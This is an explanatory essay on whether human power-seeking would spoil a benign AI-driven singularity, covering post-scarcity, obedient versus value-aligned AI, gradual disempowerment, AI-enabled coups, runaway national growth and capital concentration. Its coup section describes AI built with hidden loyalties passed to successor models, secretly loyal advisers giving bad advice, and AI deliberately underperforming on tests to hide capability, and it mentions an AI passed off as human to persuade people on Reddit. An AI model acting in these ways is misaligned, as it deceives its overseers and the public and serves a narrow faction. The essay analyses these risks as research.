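# Would human power-seeking spoil a benign technological singularity?

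## What the question assumes

A technological singularity is a period in which artificial intelligence improves so fast that it transforms the economy and society within years. Most accounts of it rest on a feedback loop in which AI that can do the work of AI researchers speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) roughly estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once the AI total is comparable to the human total, overall research effort grows far faster than it ever has, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. If the century after 1925 had run at that speed, the first test of an atomic bomb would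 have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

The loop may lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) include economic, scientific and military tasks in their definition, and they expect human extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. In a benign singularity, AI does not turn on people, and the technology is good enough that nearly everyone could live well. The definition leaves open whether they do. The question is whether some people's desire for wealth, rank and control would still spoil the result.

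People who build AI have begun to treat such questions as urgent. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that recent breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning had convinced industry insiders that superintelligence was imminent.

### What plenty leaves scarce

Post-scarcity is a state in which ordinary material goods cost almost nothing to produce. The argument for expecting it depends on labour and energy. A humanoid robot might cost $100,000 and replace a worker paid $50,000 a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it could work about five times as many hours as the worker, so it would bring in perhaps $250,000 a year and pay for itself in under six months. If the owner spends the proceeds on more robots, the stock doubles about twice a year. Energy would not limit this growth soon, because the sunlight falling on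 less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times what humanity uses now. MacAskill and Moorhouse think everyone could end up with a way of life that today's billionaires would envy.

Even so, some things would stay scarce. Robots can build more houses but not more coastline, and if wages shrink, most income could come from capital and land. Rank is a positional good, meaning its value depends on having more of it than others, so no amount of production can give everybody a high rank. Authority is scarce too, because two people cannot both have the final say on one decision. Human attention is limited by the number of people and their waking hours, and it may become more valuable. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman expects people to go on caring what other people think and do, and not to care very much about machines.

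Cosmic resources, meaning the matter and energy beyond Earth, are enormous but finite, and whoever reaches them first might keep them. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats it as possible that a leader in AI who also led in space could hold vast resources indefinitely, if claims there proved defensible.

Most of what stays scarce matters more for power than for wealth. Wealth is command over goods and services, while power is the ability to decide what happens, including what other people may do. Today each can help someone get a good deal of the other, so they are easy to confuse, but under post-scarcity they could be much less closely linked. A citizen might live better than the richest people alive now and have no say in anything. Power also doesn't require great wealth, since a head of government on an ordinary official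 salary may command an army.

People worry about capture, in which one person or a small group gains lasting control over the new wealth and the main decisions about the future. Nothing today comes close to that. Power is already very uneven, but a great many people hold some. 80,000 Hours points out that the three richest men are together worth around $1 trillion, yet no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies.

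### Who gives the orders

Researchers use the word "aligned" for two different kinds of AI. Obedient AI, usually called "intent-aligned" in technical writing, reliably does whatever its operator intends. Value-aligned AI acts on good values of its own and may refuse its operator. If a general ordered a fleet of armed drones to surround parliament, obedient drones would go, but value-aligned drones would refuse if their makers had got the values right.

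Human power-seeking matters most when AI is obedient. If AI turns against everyone, it makes little difference who hoped to rule. Fear of that outcome may restrain people because, as 80,000 Hours notes, someone planning to seize power has reason to hesitate before using AI that might turn against them. Making AI reliably obedient removes both that danger and the restraint. AI aligned with a set of values rather than with its user's orders could restore some restraint, but only by giving AI a veto over people, and someone would still have to choose the values.

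Stein-Perlman (2021), in *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk*, a post that he has since marked as no longer endorsed, put the dependence in one line: "Aligned superintelligence is good to the extent that the operator wants good things." He also wrote it as a product:

P(great future) = P(humanity survives until powerful AI) × P(that AI is aligned) × P(its controllers use it well)

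Technical work on obedience raises the middle factor but does not directly raise the last, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the "political problem" of getting the people whom AI empowers to use it for the common good. The formula holds up whatever its author now thinks of the rest of the post. It also shows why success at alignment makes the political problem more urgent, since the last factor matters only once the first two have gone well.

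Hopeful accounts address this, but briefly. Altman writes that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else, a claim that depends heavily on the good governance. He proposes first solving alignment, which he defines as getting AI to act towards what "we collectively really want" over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

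The definition in the first stage assumes a lot, because a company can train a model to follow instructions without anyone having worked out what humanity collectively wants. If the first stage delivers only obedience, a good outcome depends entirely on the second. Altman seems to see the danger. In September 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he named two ways AI progress could go catastrophically wrong. Humanity could lose control to AI, or too few people could hold extraordinary power.

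Dario Amodei, CEO of the rival company Anthropic, also wants control to stay with the public. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him insisting that AI remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He was responding to Mills's report that some of his staff favour handing some authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei argued that the old case against autocracy, that self-government is worth more than efficient decisions, applies equally to rule by AI.

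Two of the most prominent company leaders say that control should be widely held, but neither statement shows that it will be. The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts that Amodei has been consistent but thinks the companies have no worked-out plan, and that their leaders speak of democracy in the hope that somebody will figure out the rest. This is a little unfair to Altman, who does propose cheap and widespread access as a mechanism, though it may not work.

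### The worry in four steps

The economist Kaushik Basu, in *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, gives the worry in its most compact form. He finds it more realistic than a machine revolt that a handful of very rich people will use their control of powerful AI to set up a global dictatorship. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Some people still want control over others when their material wants are met.
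2. Some of those people can get it.
3. No check stops them, whether a court, an election, a rival or a refusal by the AI itself.
4. Once they have control, they use it badly.

The worry needs all four. If each step had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about 24% of the time, so a person can find every step likely and still expect things to turn out well. (The 70% is only an illustration.)

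It would be a mistake, though, to estimate each step separately and multiply. 80,000 Hours thinks it quite likely that the sort of person willing to seize power has other bad traits, which would make abuse more likely once somebody had seized it. The steps also differ greatly in how much they require. Only a few people out of billions need to want control, however many of the rest would be content with a long, quiet life. Checks on power, however, have to stop every serious attempt, at least if a single success leads to lock-in, meaning that whoever succeeds can keep the resulting state of affairs in place indefinitely.

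*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a forecast that covers roughly the first three steps. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The ranges around that figure are wide, and it comes from gut estimates combined with a simple model that also relies on gut estimates. It still gives a sense of scale, because nonplus takes capture very seriously and thinks it will probably not happen. The 23% does not account for how the people in control would behave.

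The main views differ over which of the question's four assumptions, if any, are wrong. People who expect the ambitious to capture the abundance accept all four. Those who think life could be good even under a few rulers reject the last, arguing that a secure ruler with unlimited goods has little to gain from mistreating anyone. Those who trust institutions and shared ownership deny that the checks will fail. Others deny that any person will get lasting control, because they expect AI systems to take control first or competition to leave no one in control.

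Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a serious argument for that last view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone coordinating to seize power. On their account, economies and governments have served people because they depended on people taking part, and organisations that keep humans involved will lose out to those that do not. If this argument is right, stopping every would-be dictator would not solve the larger problem.

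None of these views assumes that everyone will stop wanting control. Abundance might have that effect, but Altman, who is as hopeful as any writer cited here, expects people to find "new things to want".

### What would count as undermining it

"Spoil" has at least three senses, so two people can agree on every prediction about the future and still disagree about whether power-seeking would spoil it.

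The plainest way human power-seeking could spoil a benign singularity is by harming people. They might go hungry in the middle of plenty, or their rulers might imprison or kill them. 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what a small group with unchecked power can do. Basu compares the outcome to North Korea on a global scale.

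People might instead have health, comfort and long lives but no meaningful say in how the world is run or whether their comfort continues. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, giving his own views and not the company's, writes that people might gain tremendously from the wealth that machines create while losing their primacy in the world, either to a small number of other humans or along with everyone else. Whether this is a loss depends on what one values. Some philosophers hold that justice and a share in political decisions are good in themselves, so losing them is bad even for someone who never feels the lack. Someone who cares only about how lives feel will see mainly a risk, since comfort that depends on a ruler's permission can end if the ruler changes his mind.

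This affects the fourth step of the worry. If "badly" means cruelly, a kind ruler would be a counterexample, and the argument that people could live well under a few rulers could answer the worry. If powerlessness itself is the harm, the capture of power is enough to cause it, and the rulers' later behaviour only determines how much worse things get. A defender of benevolent rule therefore has to argue both that the rulers will be kind and that powerlessness matters little.

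The remaining sense is that the future falls far short of what it could have been, even if nobody alive would complain. Stein-Perlman illustrates this with a bargain he calls Earthly Utopia. Civilisation lasts ten billion years on Earth, and almost every life is better than the best life anyone has lived so far, but humanity may never use resources from outside the solar system. He thinks that today's elites, like almost any other group of people, would accept at once, and that wiser versions of them would probably regard the deal as the greatest catastrophe ever. His verdict assumes that an astronomical number of wonderful planets is astronomically better than one, which many people do not believe. One reader also doubted that such a future was likely or stable, because so many visions of humanity's future involve spreading into space.

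Power-seeking is harder to blame for a shortfall when the people in control are generous and well meaning but still choose the lesser future, as Stein-Perlman's controllers can. He expected extremely democratic uses of AI to have much the same problem, because most people do not want what is best either. Anyone who blames power-seeking therefore has to show that wider control would have led to a better result.

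The most promising argument for that starts from MacAskill's claim, in a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, that nobody knows enough about the best possible future to aim straight for it, and that permanently locking in today's best guesses could also lock in errors no one can yet see. Where many people hold power, at least a few are likely to question the prevailing view, and others may come to agree. A small group with lasting control could impose the beliefs it started with. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the Romans or the Victorians had been able to do that.

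## The case that human ambition would capture the abundance

In 2026 two contributors to LessWrong, an online forum known for debate about the dangers of advanced AI, discussed how risky it would be to make powerful AI obey one person or a few. One, who posts as cousin_it, thought the result would probably be terrible. The other, Seth Herd, was cautiously optimistic. They had argued in comment threads before, but this time each wrote a statement, sent it to the other privately, and then revised it to make it stronger against the other's. They exchanged revisions for about ten rounds over roughly a month and still disagreed when they agreed to stop and publish.

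That process makes cousin_it's statement a good place to find the pessimists' case at full strength, since he had about ten chances to repair whatever Herd's drafts exposed. He would rather that nobody built powerful AI, or that it were value-aligned. His argument is about what happens if AI is obedient and only a few people give the orders. (He also thinks that spreading AI widely would be safer, which Herd disputes.)

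### A ruler who needs nobody

No ruler in history has had obedient AI and completely powerless subjects, but cousin_it thinks we can learn from earlier large gaps in power. He argues that subjects have usually fared worse when power was more absolute and less accountable. His example is King Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese. The comparison is clever because it holds the ruler's character fixed, but it doesn't isolate the power gap, because Leopold also wanted rubber from the Congo. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, the long version of his side of the debate, Herd replies that past cruelty was mostly practical in this way.

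A ruler with machines to do all the work would have no such motive. cousin_it finds little comfort in that, because a ruler who needs nothing from people also has no practical reason to keep them alive and well. He might be rich enough to easily spare some land and resources for his favourite creatures, but those might not be people. He could create new beings that suited him better, or keep some existing people and discard the rest, and nobody would have any recourse.

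This part of the argument depends more on a ruler's indifference than on malice. In principle, he could enjoy his invented companions and leave everyone else alone. Others would be in serious trouble only if he had also taken control of the land, energy and machines they needed to live without him, which is roughly what "capture" means.

A ruler's goodwill might not save them either. A ruler who wanted to help everyone would have his own idea of what help was, and cousin_it imagines one who puts gay people through conversion therapy or tries to create a New Soviet Man. Governments have tried both before, but nobody could make this ruler stop.

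A wise AI adviser might talk him out of it. cousin_it answers that rulers would refuse to have such an AI, because they have always wanted yes-men. He cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it in any way. He overstates that demand a little. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

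The courts have split over this. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, but a month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing national-security work (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (18 November 2026) reports that the government asked the full court not to rehear the case.

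The episode supports cousin_it's claim that rulers want obedient AI, since even a government that answers to courts and voters treated the possibility that its AI might refuse as a security risk. It doesn't show that rulers want flattery. A general can want drones that never refuse an order and still want accurate intelligence reports. Cousin_it conflates obedience with flattery when he predicts that a sycophantic AI would let a ruler lose touch with reality.

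### Competition could use up the surplus

cousin_it expects things to be worse with several rulers. A ruler who spends more on ordinary people has less left for factories, research or weapons, so the rulers who care least about ordinary people are likely to win, even if no ruler becomes crueller.

In the comments under the debate, he went further and called post-scarcity a mistaken concept. He argued that competition can consume any amount of resources, and that anyone who refuses to use theirs to compete gets taken over. The one exception he allowed was a world where a single benevolent power gives handouts to everyone else. He imagines only competition at the top and impoverishment at the bottom, nothing as exotic as lasers in orbit.

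Military strength is a positional good. If two rivals both become a hundred times richer, neither is any safer, and each can spend a hundred times as much on arms. The same could be true of a race for land in space or for the best AI. We therefore can't infer from a forecast of enormous output how much will be left for anyone outside the contest.

Herd replied that such intense competition would probably be fairly brief. He expects the situation to settle somehow, because rivals can't spend everything on weapons forever without using them. Even if it didn't settle, he argued, 1% of an exponentially growing total would give people more material comfort than they have ever had. He also said that the exchange had cleared up a puzzle for him. If he ignored post-scarcity when picturing the future, he too would expect leaders to take most of the wealth and leave very little for everyone else.

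How good 1% would be depends on how much the economy has grown. 80,000 Hours puts world output at $110 trillion a year, or around $13,000 per person. If output grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal everything the world produces now, and dividing that equally would give each person only today's average. Output would have to grow far more than a hundredfold before 1% made everybody rich. At two doublings a year, the pace in MacAskill and Moorhouse's robot calculation, growing a hundredfold would take a little over three years. Those years could be very hard for someone who had already lost their wages, and Herd thought cousin_it was mostly talking about this kind of transition.

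On the other hand, a little generosity would cost a competing ruler surprisingly little. Take two rulers who start out equal. One reinvests everything, while the other gives ordinary people a share *s* of what he could have reinvested. By the time the first ruler's resources have multiplied by *F*, they are larger than the second ruler's by a factor of

*F*<sup>*s*</sup>

If *F* is 100 and *s* is 1%, the generous ruler is less than 5% behind, and after a billionfold growth he is about 19% behind. If he gives away 30%, he has a quarter of his rival's resources after the first hundredfold. So a ruler who gives away a lot falls far behind, while one who gives away a little falls only slightly behind, at least while everyone is still growing. This toy model leaves out war. Even small gifts could be fatal if a slight edge were enough to win a war outright, and cousin_it's conclusion depends a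 lot on whether that is so.

Even if rulers could afford to give 1%, they might not give it. cousin_it treats history as an upper limit on how good people are by nature, and he thinks the limit is low, since rich societies tolerate much homelessness that they could easily prevent. A slight wish to be generous may also come with a slight wish to dominate, and obedient AI would make both easy to satisfy.

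### The leverage people would lose

Most people today don't depend on the kindness of the powerful. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give two reasons why states and companies look after ordinary people. People bring in money, through taxes and profits, and they affect who stays in power, by voting or by posing a credible threat to the regime. A state funded by taxing its citizens' incomes gains from building schools and roads and keeping its courts honest. A technology company that badly needs programmers will offer them stock options and free laundry.

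AI that replaces workers would remove states' financial reason to invest in their citizens. States would get their revenue from AI companies and other firms that use AI, so money spent on making citizens productive would bring no return. Drago and Laine named the problem after the resource curse, the tendency of countries that live off oil or minerals to neglect their people. They expect the AI version to be stronger, because an oil state still needs some people to run it and its oil may run out.

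Drago and Laine accept the common reply that people will always want humans to do certain jobs, and that most parents, for example, would prefer a human teacher. But they answer that there would be no incentive to fund the schools. Businesses wouldn't need ordinary people as customers either, because the owners of land, energy and computing power could trade with one another to pursue their own projects, such as settling Mars. A state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might also fall behind states that didn't, which is cousin_it's point about competing rulers applied to governments.

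In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson drew on the theory of incomplete contracts, which predates the current worry. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so when something unforeseen comes up, the outcome depends on who controls what the others can't do without. A worker with indispensable knowledge can therefore command a higher income and a say in decisions. Once a machine has knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, the power that comes with it passes to the machine's owner.

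People might start to lose leverage well before machines can do everything. Kulveit and colleagues describe how firms and workers have less reason to invest in human skill at a task as soon as it looks likely to be automated, and put the money into AI instead. They call this anticipatory disinvestment.

Comparative advantage might keep people in work even if AI were better at every task, because AI's lead would be larger at some tasks than at others, and it could be profitable to leave the rest to people. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, thinks this logic starts to break down if AI is thousands of times more productive, because even a tiny cost of dealing with a person could exceed what the person adds. Even if people kept their jobs, their wages might be very low, and that matters as much for their leverage as losing the jobs would. A strike costs an employer only what it takes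 to do without the strikers, which is almost nothing if machines can replace them that cheaply.

Amodei, whose company would be among the winners, agrees with the broader worry. He writes that democracy ultimately rests on the idea that the economy needs the population as a whole, and that the social contract may stop working if this is no longer true. He worries that this breakdown has already begun. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US output in his day, which would be about $600 billion now, and Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. These figures show that wealth is very concentrated, but they are weaker evidence that ordinary people have lost leverage, since Musk's companies still needed a great many employees.

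Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on extreme power concentration in 2025, stresses that large projects require people's cooperation as well as money. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. Anyone attempting something on that scale has to persuade a lot of people that it is at least acceptable. With an AI workforce, a small group could do things that most people would find abhorrent, without needing anyone else to agree.

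In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she called labour a valuable good that nobody can seize from the person who has it, although she granted that people can be locked up. This is too strong, because slave owners seized labour for centuries, and Leopold badly needed his Congolese subjects' work but treated them no better for it. Being needed protects people only when they can refuse to work. Still, the outlook is no brighter, because people whom nobody needs would gain nothing by refusing.

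Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, asked why governments wouldn't share out the surplus. Hadshar expects them to try, but she doubts they would share it well across borders, since rich countries already let people in poor countries starve when preventing it would cost them very little. She also thinks living on handouts is less secure than having work one can withhold, because the handouts would last only as long as the state's good intentions did.

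Qureshi then raised what may be the best objection to the argument. In rich democracies, retired and unemployed people can vote, and governments broadly look after their interests even though they aren't economically productive. Perhaps people have come to believe that everyone deserves a say. Hadshar agreed that such beliefs matter but wouldn't want to rely on them. Most of the world's people don't live in democracies, and beliefs could change quickly and in strange ways once AI produces much of what people read.

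She could have added that pensioners are a poor test. They live among relatives and fellow voters who still work, and most workers expect to retire one day. No democracy has yet had to decide how to treat its citizens when it needed almost none of them. Still, the example shows that governments respond to more than incentives, so Drago and Laine's argument gives a strong reason to expect pressure towards neglect, but doesn't show that neglect is certain.

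In the future Hadshar describes, a country like the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the most generous benefits, and voters accept the arrangement because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. She worries that people would give up their political power if they were paid enough.

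In that story, abundance makes capture easier because the people at the top can afford to buy off anyone who might resist. It also requires fewer people to want control than cousin_it's case does, since a handful is enough if almost everyone else is comfortable.

### Which harms depend on facts and which on values

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours sets out several harms that could follow, which rest on different kinds of premises. The gravest is tyranny. Democracy usually keeps small groups of extremists from committing atrocities, because a government needs a large part of the population to support its general direction. Without that requirement, cruel people could do as they liked. Well-meaning rulers would also be tempted to break their promises whenever other people's interests became inconvenient, and would face no consequences for doing so. Almost everyone agrees that tyranny is bad,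 so the dispute is over the factual question of how likely such rulers would be to abuse their power.

Political disempowerment follows from capture more or less by definition, but people dispute whether it is bad in itself. Hadshar concedes that someone who values political power only as a protection against things like tyranny would have no complaint about a benevolent dictator who could permanently guarantee everyone's welfare.

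She also expects fewer ways of life, because a narrower set of people would bring a narrower set of values into the future. This prediction could be wrong, since a tolerant ruler might leave plenty of variety alone. Her view also involves a value judgement, and people disagree about whether variety is good in itself or only useful for finding out how to live.

The last harm she lists is less moral reflection. She qualifies it with a "maybe" because rulers who cared about working out what is right might bring about more reflection than would otherwise occur, though it would draw on a narrow range of experience. Whether moral thinking improves faster with many independent thinkers or a few devoted ones is largely an empirical question, and nobody has good evidence about it at this scale.

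Hadshar calls the reasoning behind these arguments more brittle than the commonsense intuition that it is wrong to hand the future to a handful of people. I think the difference is that the intuition doesn't depend on any forecast of how those people would behave. For the same reason, we can't use it to judge how bad the result would be.

cousin_it's case relies much less on contested values. He assumes that it is bad for people to be poor, coerced or discarded, which few would deny, and nearly everything else he says is a factual claim about how rulers behave and what competition does to them. Good enough evidence that secure rulers treat people well could therefore defeat most of his argument, though not Hadshar's complaint about disempowerment.

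## How a few people could gain control and keep it

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI does the work that once required many human supporters. Plotters have always needed some supporters, because a general with a few battalions can't overpower a whole country and has to convince everyone else that he has already won.

In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought explains coups using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. He says soldiers don't want to fight each other, so in a crisis most of them try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore often seize the radio station and announce that the generals are with them. If nobody contradicts them, the claim becomes more believable. Some plotters have also told a meeting of commanders that everyone present has agreed, then waited to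 see whether anybody objected.

A tenth of the army can be enough to carry out a coup, even if the other soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers don't know how their comrades feel and it is dangerous to ask. But the plotters need that tenth, and they need the rest of the country to cooperate afterwards. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so many people had stopped cooperating. In established democracies, soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be, so military coups are very rare.

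Elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power have been more successful. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. A leader who tries this still depends on judges, legislators and officials, and must keep giving them reasons to support him.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three risk factors that could make those people unnecessary. It focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers.

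The most straightforward risk is AI that openly obeys one leader. Suppose an army hurriedly buys robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The robots follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has specified which takes priority, so some will carry out an illegal order. A president could sound reasonable asking for such robots, since he is already commander-in-chief. Davidson told Filan that American law as written might even allow it, although he thinks the Constitution's design clearly goes against it. He also thinks a leader wouldn't need a brilliant AI strategist to try this, because the plan is obvious.

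AI could also have a hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this. If AI systems had replaced the company's researchers, he could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which might eventually run military equipment. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But when Davidson and colleagues published their report, such deception was basic and easy to discover, and planting it in a major model took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Detection methods will improve too, though their success will depend heavily on whether auditors have AI as good as the company's.

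The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Rising costs may leave fewer companies at the frontier, and a government might merge those that remain for security. Company managers will probably withhold the most dangerous abilities from the public and most employees, while AI takes over the work of the researchers who now need access. A few executives or officials could end up with far better advice and hacking ability than anyone who wanted to stop them.

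Each of these makes the others easier. For example, an AI workforce that openly obeys a chief executive could build hidden loyalties into other AI systems. Those systems could then perform poorly for everyone except the person they secretly serve.

Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the evidence is indirect. Davidson couldn't think of an arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize power. He suggests this is because manufacturers lack soldiers and armies buy from many suppliers, so several companies would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a monopoly on advanced AI would remove the need for other companies' help. AI that openly obeys a head of state still seems the most likely of these routes, since nothing would have to stay hidden through years of testing. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that governments will ask for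 such obedience.

A coup would not require solving alignment either. If a leader wrongly believed his robots were loyal, the coup might still succeed, and he would rule until the AI replaced him.

### Controlling what people know

If coups work by changing what people believe about one another, control of information can make up for a shortage of troops. Davidson and colleagues expect loyal AI in government to make surveillance, censorship and propaganda much easier. They also describe a newer risk, which is that a leader's opponents could rely on AI advisers that are secretly loyal to him and give bad advice on technical and political questions. AI could also deliberately do poorly on tests so that outsiders underestimate how capable an AI its owner has.

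Some evidence suggests that AI is persuasive. Davidson recalled an experiment in which AI posted on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and ranked near the top percentile of human commenters. According to Filan, the researchers probably won't publish it because they broke the forum's rules by passing the AI off as human. Persuading a stranger on Reddit is also very different from convincing an army that its government has fallen.

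Singh's theory suggests that better information could also protect a government. A minority wins only while the majority can't find out that it is a majority. If soldiers had a trustworthy way to tell each other which side they supported during a crisis, the radio announcement would influence them much less.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could also come to dominate the world without attacking anyone, simply by growing faster. If one economy grows at a rate *g* each year and another at *h*, then over *t* years the ratio of the first to the second changes by a factor of

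((1 + *g*) / (1 + *h*))<sup>*t*</sup>

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), which discusses a hopeful scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an example of how a difference in growth rates compounds. If the US economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the US economy to China's would grow by a factor of 2.5/2, or 1.25, each year. After ten years, the ratio would be about nine times its starting value.

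The same rates would let one country overtake the rest of the world combined. A country with 20% of world output produces a quarter as much as all the others together. It would pass half of world output after a little over six years and 90% after sixteen. To reach 99%, it would have to produce 99 times as much as all the others, so the ratio would have to grow 396-fold, which would take about 27 years.

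Such growth probably could not last 27 years on Earth. After eleven years, world output would already be more than 6,000 times today's. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures for solar power suggest that the planet could supply at most several thousand times humanity's current energy use. Unless each unit of output came to need much less energy, the race would have to move into space when the leader had about three-quarters of the total.

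The sum also assumes that the leader keeps growing faster. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson offers a reason why it might. Once output can buy AI and robots, which produce more output, growth may speed up as an economy gets bigger. He models an economy's size as

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is its starting size and *k* is a constant. In this model the growth rate is proportional to size, so a large economy pulls away from a small one even if they have identical technology. Take an economy that starts out twice as big as its rival. Halfway to the moment when the formula makes its output infinite, it is three times as big, and nine-tenths of the way there it is eleven times as big. No real economy gets to infinity, so the model can describe only part of the journey. Davidson also notes that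 most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much at all.

The leader could lose its advantage if the other countries trade freely with each other, because they would then behave like a single economy, and a country with a quarter of world output would be smaller than that economy. Davidson concludes that a country, or a bloc of allies, would need to start with more than half of world output. He thinks the United States might reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise from 25% to a little over 70%.

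Such a country would still need things that only others could make. The supply chain for computer chips, for instance, runs through many countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. That would be a catastrophe today, but an economy that doubled every year would make up the loss in less than two years.

He takes the spread of technology more seriously. Copying is easier than inventing, which is partly why Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. He also expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad. Their systems would tell workers in Germany how to use German factories to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many of its companies' most profitable sales. A commenter on LessWrong replied to the essay that leaks would become much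 rarer once AI had replaced the human employees who now leak secrets or spy. That seems right about secrets inside a laboratory, but customers could still learn how the robots work by taking them apart.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks a group that had just staged a coup might make that effort, so controlling one powerful country could be a step towards controlling the rest.

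He leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, which may be the biggest gap in the argument. In the 20% example, the leader's rivals together produce more than the leader for the first six years, and they can predict that they will be overtaken. Some of them have nuclear weapons, so they could make credible threats even with much less than half of world output.

A single company would find all this harder. Davidson supposes that it has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of factories and robots, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If rivals would catch up in AI within nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month to overtake the rest of the world before then. He originally thought growth that fast was unlikely, but later came to think it more plausible. The government would also have to let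 a private company acquire the industrial base for an army.

### When labour earns nothing

Today, people who start out without wealth can save part of their wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that if machines could replace workers completely, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when that happened, or to their heirs, unless governments redistributed wealth.

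Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that fortunes tend to concentrate because rich people save more and get better returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. As the rich accumulated more capital, each piece of it earned less and the workers who used it became more valuable. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour, at least in the United States. But robots that needed no workers would stay useful however many there were, so this limit on the concentration of wealth would disappear.

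How unequal people became would depend on further assumptions. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from wealth, Trammell and Patel expect that income inequality would exceed today's wealth inequality, because poorer people's wealth is mostly in ordinary houses, which contribute nothing to an automated economy. The Gini coefficient for publicly traded shares is over 0.9, and 42% of Americans own none. The highest national Gini coefficient on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

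If everyone then faced the same tax rate, saved the same share of their income, earned the same return and avoided sudden losses, inequality would stay at some very high level, for which Trammell and Patel suggest 0.95 as an illustration. If some people saved more or got better returns, inequality would keep rising. By the same formula used for countries, the ratio between a fortune growing by 20% a year and one growing by 15% would increase about eightfold in fifty years. Trammell and Patel expect such differences to persist because the fastest-growing companies are often private, and small investors can't buy into them. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

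The ranking among owners would still shift somewhat, since patient savers would overtake big spenders. But the division between owners and everyone else would freeze, because a person with no capital and no wage has nothing to invest.

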